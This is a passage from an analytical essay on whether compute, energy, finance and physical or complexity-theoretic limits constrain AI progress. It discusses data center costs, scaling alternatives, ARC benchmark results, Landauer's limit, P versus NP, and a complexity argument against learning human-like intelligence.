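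Colossus 2 shows how a developer can avoid some of that waiting. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) says land clearing began in February 2025. The first 239 megawatts were running that October, and the site reached 946 megawatts in June 2026, 16 months after the start, at a cost of $35.8 billion. xAI powered the site with gas turbines it installed just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there. Still, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* had projected that the site would reach the equivalent of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, and it should now not pass that level until early 2027.

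Developers can afford private power plants because electricity is a small part of their costs. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* puts energy at 2 to 6 percent of the cost of developing a leading model. In the 2024 analysis, building and running new gas plants with carbon capture would have added about 20 percent to the price of a developer's chips, rising to 40 percent by 2030 as chips got cheaper. A company that has ordered tens of billions of dollars of chips will pay that to avoid leaving them idle for five years.

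This route works less well when local residents object. In November 2026, local votes in the United States went against data centers. A local ban reduces the number of sites that already have permits and a large power connection, which were scarce before the votes, although the chips and money can go to another county or country. If opposition spreads from towns to states, it could slow construction more than any shortage of equipment, and a forecast based on engineering would miss it.

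Memory is harder to work around, because every developer needs it and few companies make it. The 2024 analysis found that high-bandwidth memory was nearly sold out until 2026, and that much of the growth in supply came from production lines converted from ordinary memory. The shortage has since raised prices. Memory rose from 52 percent of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 to 63 percent, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Hourly chip rental prices also rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, which Epoch attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI. High prices encourage manufacturers to build more factories, but these take years to build, and until they open each dollar buys less compute than the long-run trend in chip prices suggests.

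### Whether the money comes back

Large cloud companies pay for most of the construction. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts their capital spending at $416 billion in 2025 and $777 billion in 2026. Total spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year, or almost 1 percent of world output.

The cloud companies need outside money to keep increasing their capital spending. Epoch AI found that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was growing by about 70 percent a year and cash flow from operations by about 23 percent. On trend, spending would exceed cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. Amazon had almost reached that point earlier. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year. The companies remain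 profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data center over its lifetime. Alphabet has raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*.

Lenders have been willing to finance AI growth so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt for chips and data centers for Anthropic, which announced the plan when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Suppliers made most of this borrowing possible by guaranteeing part of the payments. Broadcom, which sells the chips, backs $30 billion of the debt, most of which pays 5.75 percent interest. Investors who lent $4.5 billion without the guarantee, and who are repaid last, asked for 8.5 percent. Epoch concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint. That seems right for 2026, but Broadcom's own business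 depends on AI construction, so a slump that stopped Anthropic from paying would also hurt Broadcom.

Skeptics doubt that revenue will ever repay the investment. In *AI Capex Arms Race*, Dubach puts direct AI revenue at about 15 percent of spending on AI infrastructure. He cites David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia, who calculated that the industry needs $600 billion in annual revenue to justify what it is building, compared with the $50 to $100 billion it was earning. The AI100 panel likewise concluded that AI is not yet earning enough to cover its costs.

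Revenue has grown quickly since then. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annual revenue rate rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's rate rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion at the end of July, according to Channel Insider's *Anthropic Widens Lead Over OpenAI as Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026). Together the two companies were earning about $105 billion a year. If that tripled annually, it would pass $600 billion in early 2028, though the sum needed to justify the spending is growing too. Anthropic's sales more than covered its compute bill, which was nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, or about $40 billion a year. This is much better evidence of demand than anyone had in 2024, but it isn't conclusive, because the lenders will need those revenues to last for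 many years and the chips may lose their value sooner.

### When a training run would cost one percent of world output

One way to estimate how long the largest training runs could keep getting more expensive is to calculate when one would cost one percent of world output. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million in hardware and energy, according to *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). Poleg, in *The price of the frontier*, finds that the record has risen roughly tenfold since, which puts it at about $400 million in mid-2026. One percent of world output is about $1.1 trillion, or 2,750 times as much. The number of years until a run costs that much is the logarithm of 2,750 divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor.

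From 2016 to 2024, costs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (95 percent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). The last two rows of the table are based on slower growth.

| Yearly growth in cost | Years from mid-2026 | Cost passes 1% of world output |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1-fold | 7 | 2033 |
| 2.4-fold | 9 | 2035 |
| 2.0-fold | 11 | 2037 |
| 1.5-fold | 20 | 2046 |
| 1.2-fold | 43 | about 2070 |

Recent growth, tenfold in a little over three years, is about 2.0-fold a year, at the low end of the measured range. A more gradual slowdown gives a date in between. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year until mid-2030 and 1.5-fold a year after that, a run would pass the mark in 2041. These dates assume constant world output. If output grew by 3 percent a year, the 2035 date would be only about four months later, but the last date in the table would be eight years later.

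The dates are optimistic in one respect, because they are based on only the share of the machines' cost that a single run uses up, and someone has to buy the machines first. If the price of the largest site also grew 2.4-fold a year, starting from the $35.8 billion for Colossus 2, it would pass $1.1 trillion in 2030, although the owner could use the site for several years and for many purposes.

The industry will have to slow down sooner still. Its total spending is already near 1 percent of world output, and at 70 percent growth a year it would reach 10 percent around the beginning of 2031. According to Epoch's 2026 analysis of who uses AI compute, Anthropic and OpenAI had perhaps 15 to 20 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. They can grow faster than the industry for a few years by taking a larger share. Once they can no longer do that, keeping up fourfold growth would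 require the world's spending on AI hardware to more than double every year, which Epoch considers feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Financial analysts expect much slower growth. According to Vanguard, the consensus is that spending by the large cloud companies will rise to about $1.1 trillion in 2027 and then stay nearly flat until 2030. AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year, so with flat budgets, the computing power added each year would grow about 1.3-fold instead of 2.5-fold. But these forecasts have a poor record. The consensus for 2026 spending rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July.

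Even if yearly spending stopped growing, the total stock of chips would keep growing, because chips bought in earlier years keep working. The reducible loss would therefore keep falling, but more slowly. The supply of memory, power connections and willing investors limits how fast training compute can grow and at what price, but does not by itself determine what a given amount of compute can achieve.

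## The case that the costs belong to one method

How much a model gains from a given amount of compute depends on how developers train it. Several prominent researchers, including some who helped make large neural networks work, think today's training wastes most of its compute and data, and that its cost is therefore weak evidence of what machine intelligence has to cost. They disagree about what is missing, and most of their alternatives remain unproven at scale.

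### Smaller networks

Sara Hooker, a former head of research at the language-model company Cohere, thinks the field has mistaken size for progress. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling* (2025), she points to small models that beat much larger ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has 4.5 percent as many parameters. Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* adds that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public ranking of open models.

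Counting parameters overstates the saving, because a small network can train on more text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, while Falcon's developers used 3.5 trillion. By the usual estimate of 6 × parameters × tokens, Llama took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP and Falcon about 4 × 10^24. Llama therefore needed about a fifth of Falcon's training compute, with less than a twentieth of its parameters. It needed nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, which was trained on only 366 billion tokens. A fivefold saving in less than a year is still impressive, and a small model also takes much less compute to run.

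Hooker credits much of the recent progress to techniques that add little training compute. Developers can train an existing model further on examples of good answers, let it look up documents, or let it reason step by step. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, though the larger model must be trained first. She expects future gains from more compute when a model is used, from synthetic data that developers can shape to their needs, and from better ways for people and models to work together.

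By late 2026, the largest developers had adopted most of this program, but they added the techniques to large training runs instead of replacing those runs. Hooker has since co-founded Adaption Labs, a startup working on models that keep adapting after release. Her evidence is good reason to doubt that more parameters are the best thing to spend money on, but it is weaker evidence that a developer could reach the frontier without a lot of compute.

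### Better generalization

Ilya Sutskever sees a deeper fault in how models generalize. He co-created AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, and later became OpenAI's chief scientist. In a talk in December 2024, he predicted that pretraining in its familiar form would end, because compute keeps growing but there is only one internet to train on. A year later, in Dwarkesh Podcast's *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he argued that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

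Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every known technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first, which would explain why they can excel on tests and still make odd mistakes in ordinary work.

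Ilya Sutskever expects another hundredfold increase in scale to make a difference without transforming what AI can do, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025). With a compute exponent of 1/6, that increase would more than halve the reducible loss. His view is therefore consistent with the scaling law, but he denies that lower loss will produce the kind of learning he wants.

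Sutskever thinks one missing element may be a good value function, an estimate of how well an attempt is going before it ends. In reinforcement learning, a model may work for thousands of steps and receive a reward only for the final answer. A good value function could show much earlier that an approach was failing, so the model would waste less computation on it. Sutskever compares the role of a value function to that of emotions in human decisions. He has not disclosed how he intends to improve generalization.

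His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has raised about $8 billion since 2024 and has about 50 employees, but it had released no model, product or paper by November 25, 2026, according to FutureSearch's *When Will Safe Superintelligence Release a Model* (2026). An investor had predicted a launch in August. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) reported speculation that the model would update its own parameters while reading a document, whereas existing models keep new information only for the length of a conversation. FutureSearch gives a 40 percent chance that SSI will release nothing through 2028.

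Nvidia invested in SSI after seeing its unpublished research, in a deal that will increase SSI's compute tenfold (NVIDIA, 2026). Sutskever said the research was "worthy of scaling up". The investment is weak evidence that the method works, since Nvidia also sells the chips. But the deal shows that Sutskever still expects to need a lot of compute, even if his method learns more from each example.

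### Learning from video and from action

Yann LeCun developed convolutional networks, the standard design for image recognition, in the late 1980s and later spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist. He left Meta in late 2025 to build a different kind of system. In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports LeCun's argument that language models handle sequences of symbols well but will not reach real intelligence, because they lack the understanding of the physical world that a child gets by watching it.

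LeCun proposes a world model, a network that predicts how a situation will change after a given action. A robot could try out several actions inside the model before moving. In his design, the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), the network turns earlier and later video frames into compact lists of numbers and predicts the later list from the earlier one. Because it does not have to predict every pixel of the later frame, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

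In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then on 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using the network could pick up and move objects in laboratories that were not in the training data. Choosing an action took 16 seconds, compared with four minutes for a model that generated video. The method greatly reduced planning time and needed little robot data, but the initial training was still extensive and used gradient descent on a large neural network.

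LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised $1.03 billion. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that papers from his circle in May 2026 supported the JEPA training objective but showed that current models are brittle. According to ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), AMI and other leading developers of world models disclose little about their work, so outsiders cannot compare its costs with those of language models.

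Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the development of DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitating human data cannot take a system far beyond what people already know. They think an agent should also learn over months or years from the results of its own actions. Its rewards should come from measurable outcomes, such as a patient's resting heart rate, and not only from a person's opinion of an answer.

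People who make this case use AlphaProof, a DeepMind system for proving theorems, as their main example. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated about 100 million more by practicing with a program that checks proofs. This overcame a shortage of data by using more computation. Learning from experience may therefore remove the limit set by the supply of human text without making training cheap.

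Learning from experience also has to overcome neural networks' known tendency to get worse at learning new tasks as training continues. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of image-classification tasks. Accuracy fell from 89 percent on early tasks to 77 percent on the 2,000th, about as low as a simple linear model. Continually resetting a few little-used units prevented most of the decline. OaK, Sutton's proposed architecture for learning from experience, depends on reliable continual learning, which he says researchers have not yet achieved. Silver has left DeepMind to found Ineffable Intelligence, which pursues the same program. Developers of language models have also made reinforcement learning a large part of training, although their models still begin with human text.

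### Intelligence as efficiency

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning software Keras, gives a theoretical basis for the view that high cost is a defect. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks. He objects to measuring skill alone because developers can raise a system's skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge, without making it more intelligent. For example, a chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to learn checkers.

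His measure has three main terms. Priors are the relevant knowledge a system has before it begins to learn a task. Experience is the information it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty measures how far the situations in the test differ from those in its experience. Leaving out the weights that Chollet gives to different tasks and skill levels, the measure for one task is roughly

generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

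and the intelligence of the system is an average over many tasks.

Suppose two systems each start with 10 units of relevant knowledge and reach the same skill at a new game. If one needs 90 units of experience and the other needs 990, their totals are 100 and 1,000 units. The first system is then ten times as intelligent on this task, even though the two play equally well.

On this definition, the cost of a method cannot cap intelligence. A system that needs vast amounts of data is less intelligent than one that reaches the same skill with little. If the first system became too expensive to improve, people would have reached the limit of what they could buy with an inefficient learner, but that would not rule out a more efficient, and therefore more intelligent, one.

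The conclusion is clearer for data than for compute, because Chollet's formula measures information, not FLOP or electricity. A machine that learned from three examples but used a power station's entire output would still score highly. Chollet mentions computation, time and energy as possible additions to the measure, and they would have to be included before a training run could be called unintelligent for using too much computation or energy.

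Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define intelligence by performance in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their measure is the agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Intelligence of agent π = sum over environments μ of 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simpler environments count for more, and adding ten bits to K cuts an environment's weight to about a thousandth.

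An agent that needs more experience to learn loses some reward along the way, which lowers its score on Legg and Hutter's measure. But the score doesn't count how much computation the agent uses. AIXI has the highest possible score, and it is a theoretical agent that no real computer could run because it considers every computable environment. By this definition, a model that cost one percent of world output to train could be extremely intelligent, and high costs would limit how much intelligence people could afford to build.

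Choosing between these definitions cannot settle whether a more efficient learner exists. A company that wants a new drug cares how well a system designs drugs and how much it costs to use, and calling the system unintelligent changes neither. Chollet's definition is more useful as a guide to research, because it leads researchers to study tasks that training data does not already cover.

### What the ARC tests found

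Chollet published such a set of tasks, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his 2019 paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry. The ARC Prize foundation, which Chollet co-founded, released the harder ARC-AGI-2 in 2025.

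Scaling alone at first brought little improvement on the original ARC test. By ARC Prize's figures, GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5 percent in 2024, after an enormous increase in training. Then, in December 2024, an early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 88 percent, at an estimated cost of $4,500 per puzzle.

In 2025, very small networks did surprisingly well on ARC puzzles. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, from *Less is More* (2025), has only 7 million parameters and improves its answer by passing it through the same small network many times. ARC Prize measured its score on ARC-AGI-1 at 40 percent. Isaac Liao and Albert Gu's CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It trains from scratch on each puzzle, yet it solved 20 percent of a public set.

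The table gives ARC Prize's results for the harder test. NVARC, the winner of the foundation's 2025 contest, was tested on a different hidden set of puzzles, so its score is only roughly comparable to the others.

| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 16% | $2.17 |
| Tiny Recursive Model, 7 million parameters | October 2025 | 6% | $2.10 |
| NVARC, 4 billion parameters | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
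| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 54% | $15.72 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | February 2026 | 85% | $13.62 |

Grok 4 did better than the Tiny Recursive Model at almost the same price per puzzle, but the smaller model's price includes its training on the puzzles, whereas Grok's covers only its use. The smaller model trained on four H100 chips for about three days, which allows at most about 10^21 FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about 500,000 times as much. Grok can also write software and answer questions about law, so it would be unfair to count all of its training toward one puzzle test, but also unfair to ignore that training when comparing how efficiently the two models learned.

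NVARC is the strongest evidence for small, specialized models, since it scored higher than Grok 4 at less than a tenth of the price. But its developers at Nvidia trained it on a large collection of artificial puzzles that bigger language models had helped create, so part of the cost of its skill is the cost of those models.

The large general models have since pulled far ahead. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 in November 2026, according to ARC Prize's results as quoted by Zvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Costs had already dropped sharply on the original test. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5 percent on it for $11.64 per puzzle, slightly better than the early o3 at about 1/390 of the price.

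ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, comes closer to measuring Chollet's idea of efficient learning. It tests systems on unfamiliar games without instructions and compares the number of actions they need with the number people need. The leading models scored under 1 percent at launch. Zvi reports that by November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 percent on the standard setup and GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 percent. Astra reached 100 percent with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

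These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that large neural networks cannot learn unfamiliar tasks. But they do not refute Chollet's definition, because the score leaves out most of the experience a model received before the test, which may include many similar puzzles. In its review of the 2025 results, ARC Prize noted that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC color codes in its reasoning although the prompt did not mention them, which suggests that ARC material was well represented in its training data.

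Chollet also sees the success of reasoning models as partial support for his own approach. He wants to combine learning with program search, in which a computer tries many short programs until it finds one that fits the examples. The number of possible programs grows exponentially with their length, so the search needs a neural network to predict which ones are worth trying. He described o3 as doing something similar with programs written in ordinary language. Whether that makes reasoning models a new method depends on how broadly one defines the old one. Ndea, the company he founded with Mike Knoop in 2025, aims to build learned program search more directly, but OpenAI and Anthropic hold the leading ARC scores as of late 2026.

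### The bitter lesson and the hardware lottery

When large models overtake specialist ones, they repeat a familiar pattern in AI. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Sutton argues that general methods that use growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human expertise. In chess, many researchers tried to program an understanding of strategy, but IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 mainly through massive search. The same happened in Go two decades later, with learning added to search, and statistical methods had similar success in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton argues that built-in expertise helps at first but stops helping as computation gets cheaper.

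This history is a serious problem for anyone who expects expert knowledge to replace scale, as Thompson and colleagues thought it might. It could also be a problem for program search if people have to choose the basic operations by hand. It is much less of a problem for Sutskever and Silver, who want general learning methods and plan to use a lot of compute. Sutton does not think the lesson favors language models. He regards their dependence on human text as another way of building in human knowledge, and expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

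The bitter lesson is therefore compatible with a cheaper method. It is about which methods benefit most from more compute, and it gives no reason to think today's cost curve is the best possible. As Ord noted, companies could run a more efficient learner in their existing data centers, so total spending might not fall, but each dollar would buy more capability.

Hooker questions whether the record is a fair comparison. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), she argues that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, even if another idea is better. MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism* notes that she applies this to AI progress in general. Her main example is neural networks. Researchers had worked out the essential training method and convolutional networks by the end of the 1980s, but neural networks did not win decisively until 2012, when researchers ran them on graphics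 chips designed for video games.

In 2012, a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, another team did comparable work with two processor cores and four graphics chips. Someone comparing methods before the switch to graphics chips could easily have concluded that neural networks were too expensive to be practical.

Neural networks may now have the hardware advantage they once lacked. Graphics chips are fast when thousands of units perform the same multiplication at once. Program search fits them poorly because different candidate programs require different operations. Chipmakers design their next products for existing customers, which makes unusual methods relatively more expensive. Hooker's argument therefore gives a plausible reason why program search could look worse than it is.

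It explains less about the other programs. SSI and AMI use neural networks, and SSI has just obtained a large supply of Nvidia's newest chips. The two companies have raised $9 billion, which is little more than 1 percent of what the large cloud companies are spending in 2026. That is still enough for substantial experiments, but neither company has published a result that shows a general learner with a better cost curve.

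Supporters of a failed method can always blame the hardware, so they need to show an advantage where chips matter little, such as on small problems, where even a program that suits the hardware poorly can run at a reasonable price. The tiny ARC networks showed such an advantage in one narrow domain, with far less training compute than any large language model. However, they are also neural networks, which their developers trained by gradient descent on Nvidia chips. Their success is good evidence that the cost of a skill can vary enormously within deep learning, but not that a different kind of learner would be cheaper.

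## The case that some limits bind every intelligent system

A more efficient learner might avoid the costs of today's neural networks, but it would still run on physical hardware and could observe only part of the world. Some limits follow from those facts or from mathematics, so they would apply to whatever replaced deep learning. They matter to the cost question only if they are close to present performance, because a limit a million times higher would be no reason to expect a slowdown.

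In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind sort these limits into six kinds.

| Kind of limit | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| Physics | Signals faster than light, and unlimited calculation or storage with finite matter and energy |
| Real time | Learning the result of an experiment before it has run, unless a simulation is accurate enough to replace it |
| Manipulating matter | Instant construction, and arrangements of matter that finite space and energy do not allow |
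| Ignorance | Perfect prediction or control from incomplete and imprecise observations |
| Complexity | Fast exact solutions to every case of certain problems, if P ≠ NP |
| Logic | A procedure that answers every mathematical question |

### The energy cost of a bit

The physicist Rolf Landauer showed in 1961 that erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Erasure turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one, so the memory loses entropy, which has to go into its surroundings. At room temperature the minimum heat is about 3 × 10^-21 joules.

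Nvidia's H100 chip draws 700 watts and performs at most about 10^15 16-bit operations a second, so each operation takes about 7 × 10^-13 joules. That is about 250 million times Landauer's figure. The newer B200 draws about 1,000 watts and performs 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second, so its energy per operation is still about 150 million times Landauer's figure.

This comparison is only rough, because one FLOP is not one erased bit. D'Ambrosia, Daniels and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression*, use a more general form of Landauer's bound:

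minimum energy = kT ln 2 × (entropy of the input − entropy of the output)

Entropy here is the average number of bits needed to record something. Multiplying two 16-bit numbers and keeping a 16-bit answer discards about 16 bits, which narrows the H100's gap from 250 million to about 15 million. But the bound for a whole calculation depends only on its input and output. A program could perform a million operations on the same input without raising the minimum if it could undo its intermediate steps instead of erasing them. When D'Ambrosia and colleagues applied the bound to fitting a straight line, the number of data points contributed most to the bound, and less noisy data lowered it.

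The same formula gives an extremely low minimum energy for a language model. Chinchilla trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, each carrying at most about 15 bits. Erasing all of that text needs only about 6 × 10^-8 joules, while the 6 × 10^23 FLOP used to train Chinchilla would take about 4 × 10^11 joules even at an H100's peak efficiency.

Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, measure learning by how many bits about its environment a system newly stores for each joule it uses. If the system reuses its memory, the limit at room temperature is about 3.5 × 10^20 bits per joule, which they describe as far beyond current hardware. The limit disappears if the system is given blank memory and the energy used to blank it isn't counted, because a reversible operation can then copy information into that memory with arbitrarily little heat. Any claim to have beaten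 Landauer's limit therefore has to include the energy used to prepare the memory.

Silicon chips will probably stop getting more efficient long before they get near Landauer's limit. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023), Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimate that processors built from conventional transistors could become about 200 times more efficient than those of the time. That limit applies only to this way of building chips. If efficiency keeps quadrupling every six years, as Epoch AI expected for the period to 2030, chips would reach that limit in about 23 years. The 15-million-fold gain needed to reach Landauer's limit would take about 70 years.

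### How much a kilogram can compute

Other physical limits apply even to a computer that never erases anything. Quantum mechanics ties how fast a system can change to its energy. Bremermann's limit follows from this and caps processing at about 10^50 bits per second for each kilogram of matter. The Bekenstein bound limits how much information can fit in a region of a given size and energy. For a kilogram inside a sphere of 10-centimeter radius, the bound is about 3 × 10^42 bits.

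In *Ultimate Physical Limits to Computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd combined limits of this kind to calculate that a one-kilogram, one-liter "ultimate laptop" could perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations per second on about 10^31 bits. To reach that speed, the laptop would have to turn its entire mass into energy, and it would resemble a thermonuclear explosion. All the AI chips bought worldwide by the end of 2025 can together perform about 2 × 10^22 FLOP per second. Lloyd's limit is about 28 orders of magnitude higher, and although his operations are simpler than a FLOP, no reasonable conversion would close that gap.

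The speed of light is a more practical constraint on very large machines. A computer spread over the whole Earth could send a message through the planet and back at most about 12 times a second, so its distant parts would have to work mostly independently. A machine the size of a data center does not have this problem.

These figures give no reason to expect a physical ceiling near human intelligence. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so human intelligence is physically possible at that power, and a large AI site has tens of millions of times as much.

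### Why nobody can build AIXI

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, and it marks the upper end of what any learner could achieve. It treats every possible program as a hypothesis about what produces its observations, and gives shorter programs more weight. As evidence comes in, it drops the programs that do not fit and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward over the rest.

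To calculate those weights exactly, AIXI would have to determine which programs will eventually produce the data it has seen. Some programs run forever without producing anything, and Alan Turing proved that no program can identify all of them. If one could, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite, so the prediction would always be wrong. *From “More Is Different” to Algorithmic Emergence* explains that the length of the shortest program for a given piece of data, which sets the weights in Legg and Hutter's measure, is uncomputable for the same reason. A program that could always compute this length could also be used to solve Turing's problem.

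Real machines can still approximate AIXI. Genewein and colleagues note that some algorithms are guaranteed to get closer as they receive more computing power, although the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing compute for linear gains. For example, a search through every program 100 bits long, about the length of 12 characters of ordinary text, would test about 10^30 programs. That is more than the total number of operations (2 × 10^29 FLOP) in the largest training run that Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030.

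AIXI also shows how little experience an ideal learner would need. It uses Ray Solomonoff's method of prediction, whose total error depends on how complicated the world is. If a 1,000-bit program generates an endless sequence of bits, the squared errors in the method's predicted probabilities add up to at most about 350, however long the sequence runs. No one knows the length of the shortest program for the real world, so we can't use this result to judge how far today's models are from ideal. But incomputability only rules out reaching the ideal exactly, and creates no barrier at any level below it.

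### What hard problems rule out

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class for which a proposed solution is easy to check, though it may be hard to find. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a list of 300 names is easy, but nobody knows how to find such a group significantly faster than by trying every possible one.

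A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for everything in NP. Most theorists believe P ≠ NP, which would mean no such algorithm exists, but nobody had proved it as of December 3, 2026. Fortnow does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. Aaronson (2026) put his confidence that P ≠ NP at 96 percent in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 after AI systems refuted a related conjecture, then raised it after Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic version of P ≠ NP.

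The refuted conjecture was the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions with three variables each. The hypothesis held that any algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps, where n is the number of variables and c is some constant above zero. As Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI published an algorithm in October 2026 that needs, apart from a polynomial factor, only

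2^(O(n log log n / √(log n)))

steps. Anthropic released its own refutation soon afterward. Cook (2026), in *An elementary refutation of ETH*, describes a simpler proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted in November, after using ChatGPT to explore possible constructions.

The refutation shows that theorists were wrong about a limit they had treated as a working assumption since 1999, but it does not make 3-SAT any easier in practice. If the hidden constant were one, the new exponent for a million variables would be only about 3 percent smaller than n. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10^10000 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Fortnow points out that the result gives nothing new for some other famous NP problems, such as finding the shortest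 tour through a list of cities.

Even a proof of P ≠ NP would be a statement about worst cases. It would mean that every fast algorithm fails on some instances of an NP-hard problem. The instances that people care about could still be easy, and programs for solving problems like 3-SAT already work well on many of them. (The reverse is also possible. P could equal NP with an algorithm too slow to use.)

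Accepting an approximate answer helps only up to a point. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, doing even slightly better than the best standard method is NP-hard. One such problem is Max Cut, which asks how to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. The standard method guarantees about 87.8 percent of the maximum, and guaranteeing more for every network is NP-hard. If P ≠ NP, even a superintelligence could not guarantee more with a fast algorithm, although it might do much better on most real networks.

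### A proof that learning cannot reach human-like intelligence

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues try to apply complexity theory more directly to AI. They argue that producing human-like intelligence by learning from data is intractable, whatever the learning method.

In the thought experiment, an engineer named Dr. Ingenia can draw as many examples of human behavior as she likes, each pairing a situation with what a person did in it. The data has no errors, and she can use any machine-learning method, even one not yet invented. Her task, called AI-by-Learning, is to find a program of limited size that responds to new situations as a person might. The standard is deliberately low. Her program has to do only slightly better than random choice, which would succeed 10 percent of the time if a tenth of all possible behaviors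 were appropriate in a situation. Her method may also fail on most attempts, as long as its chance of success is not negligible.

The proof uses a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Given examples of inputs paired with an answer of 0 or 1, the problem is to tell whether some small, fast program predicts every answer correctly or no small program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that this problem is intractable, assuming that no fast algorithm, even a randomized one, can solve NP-hard problems.

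Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. She could give it the examples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were situations and behaviors, test the resulting program on new examples, and repeat this enough times before keeping the best program. If that program did better than chance, a perfect program must exist, and otherwise none does. Her method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which contradicts Hirahara's result. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that no fast method for AI-by-Learning can exist and that any system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", which seems human-like only because people have not tested it rigorously. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language, reasoning and perception.

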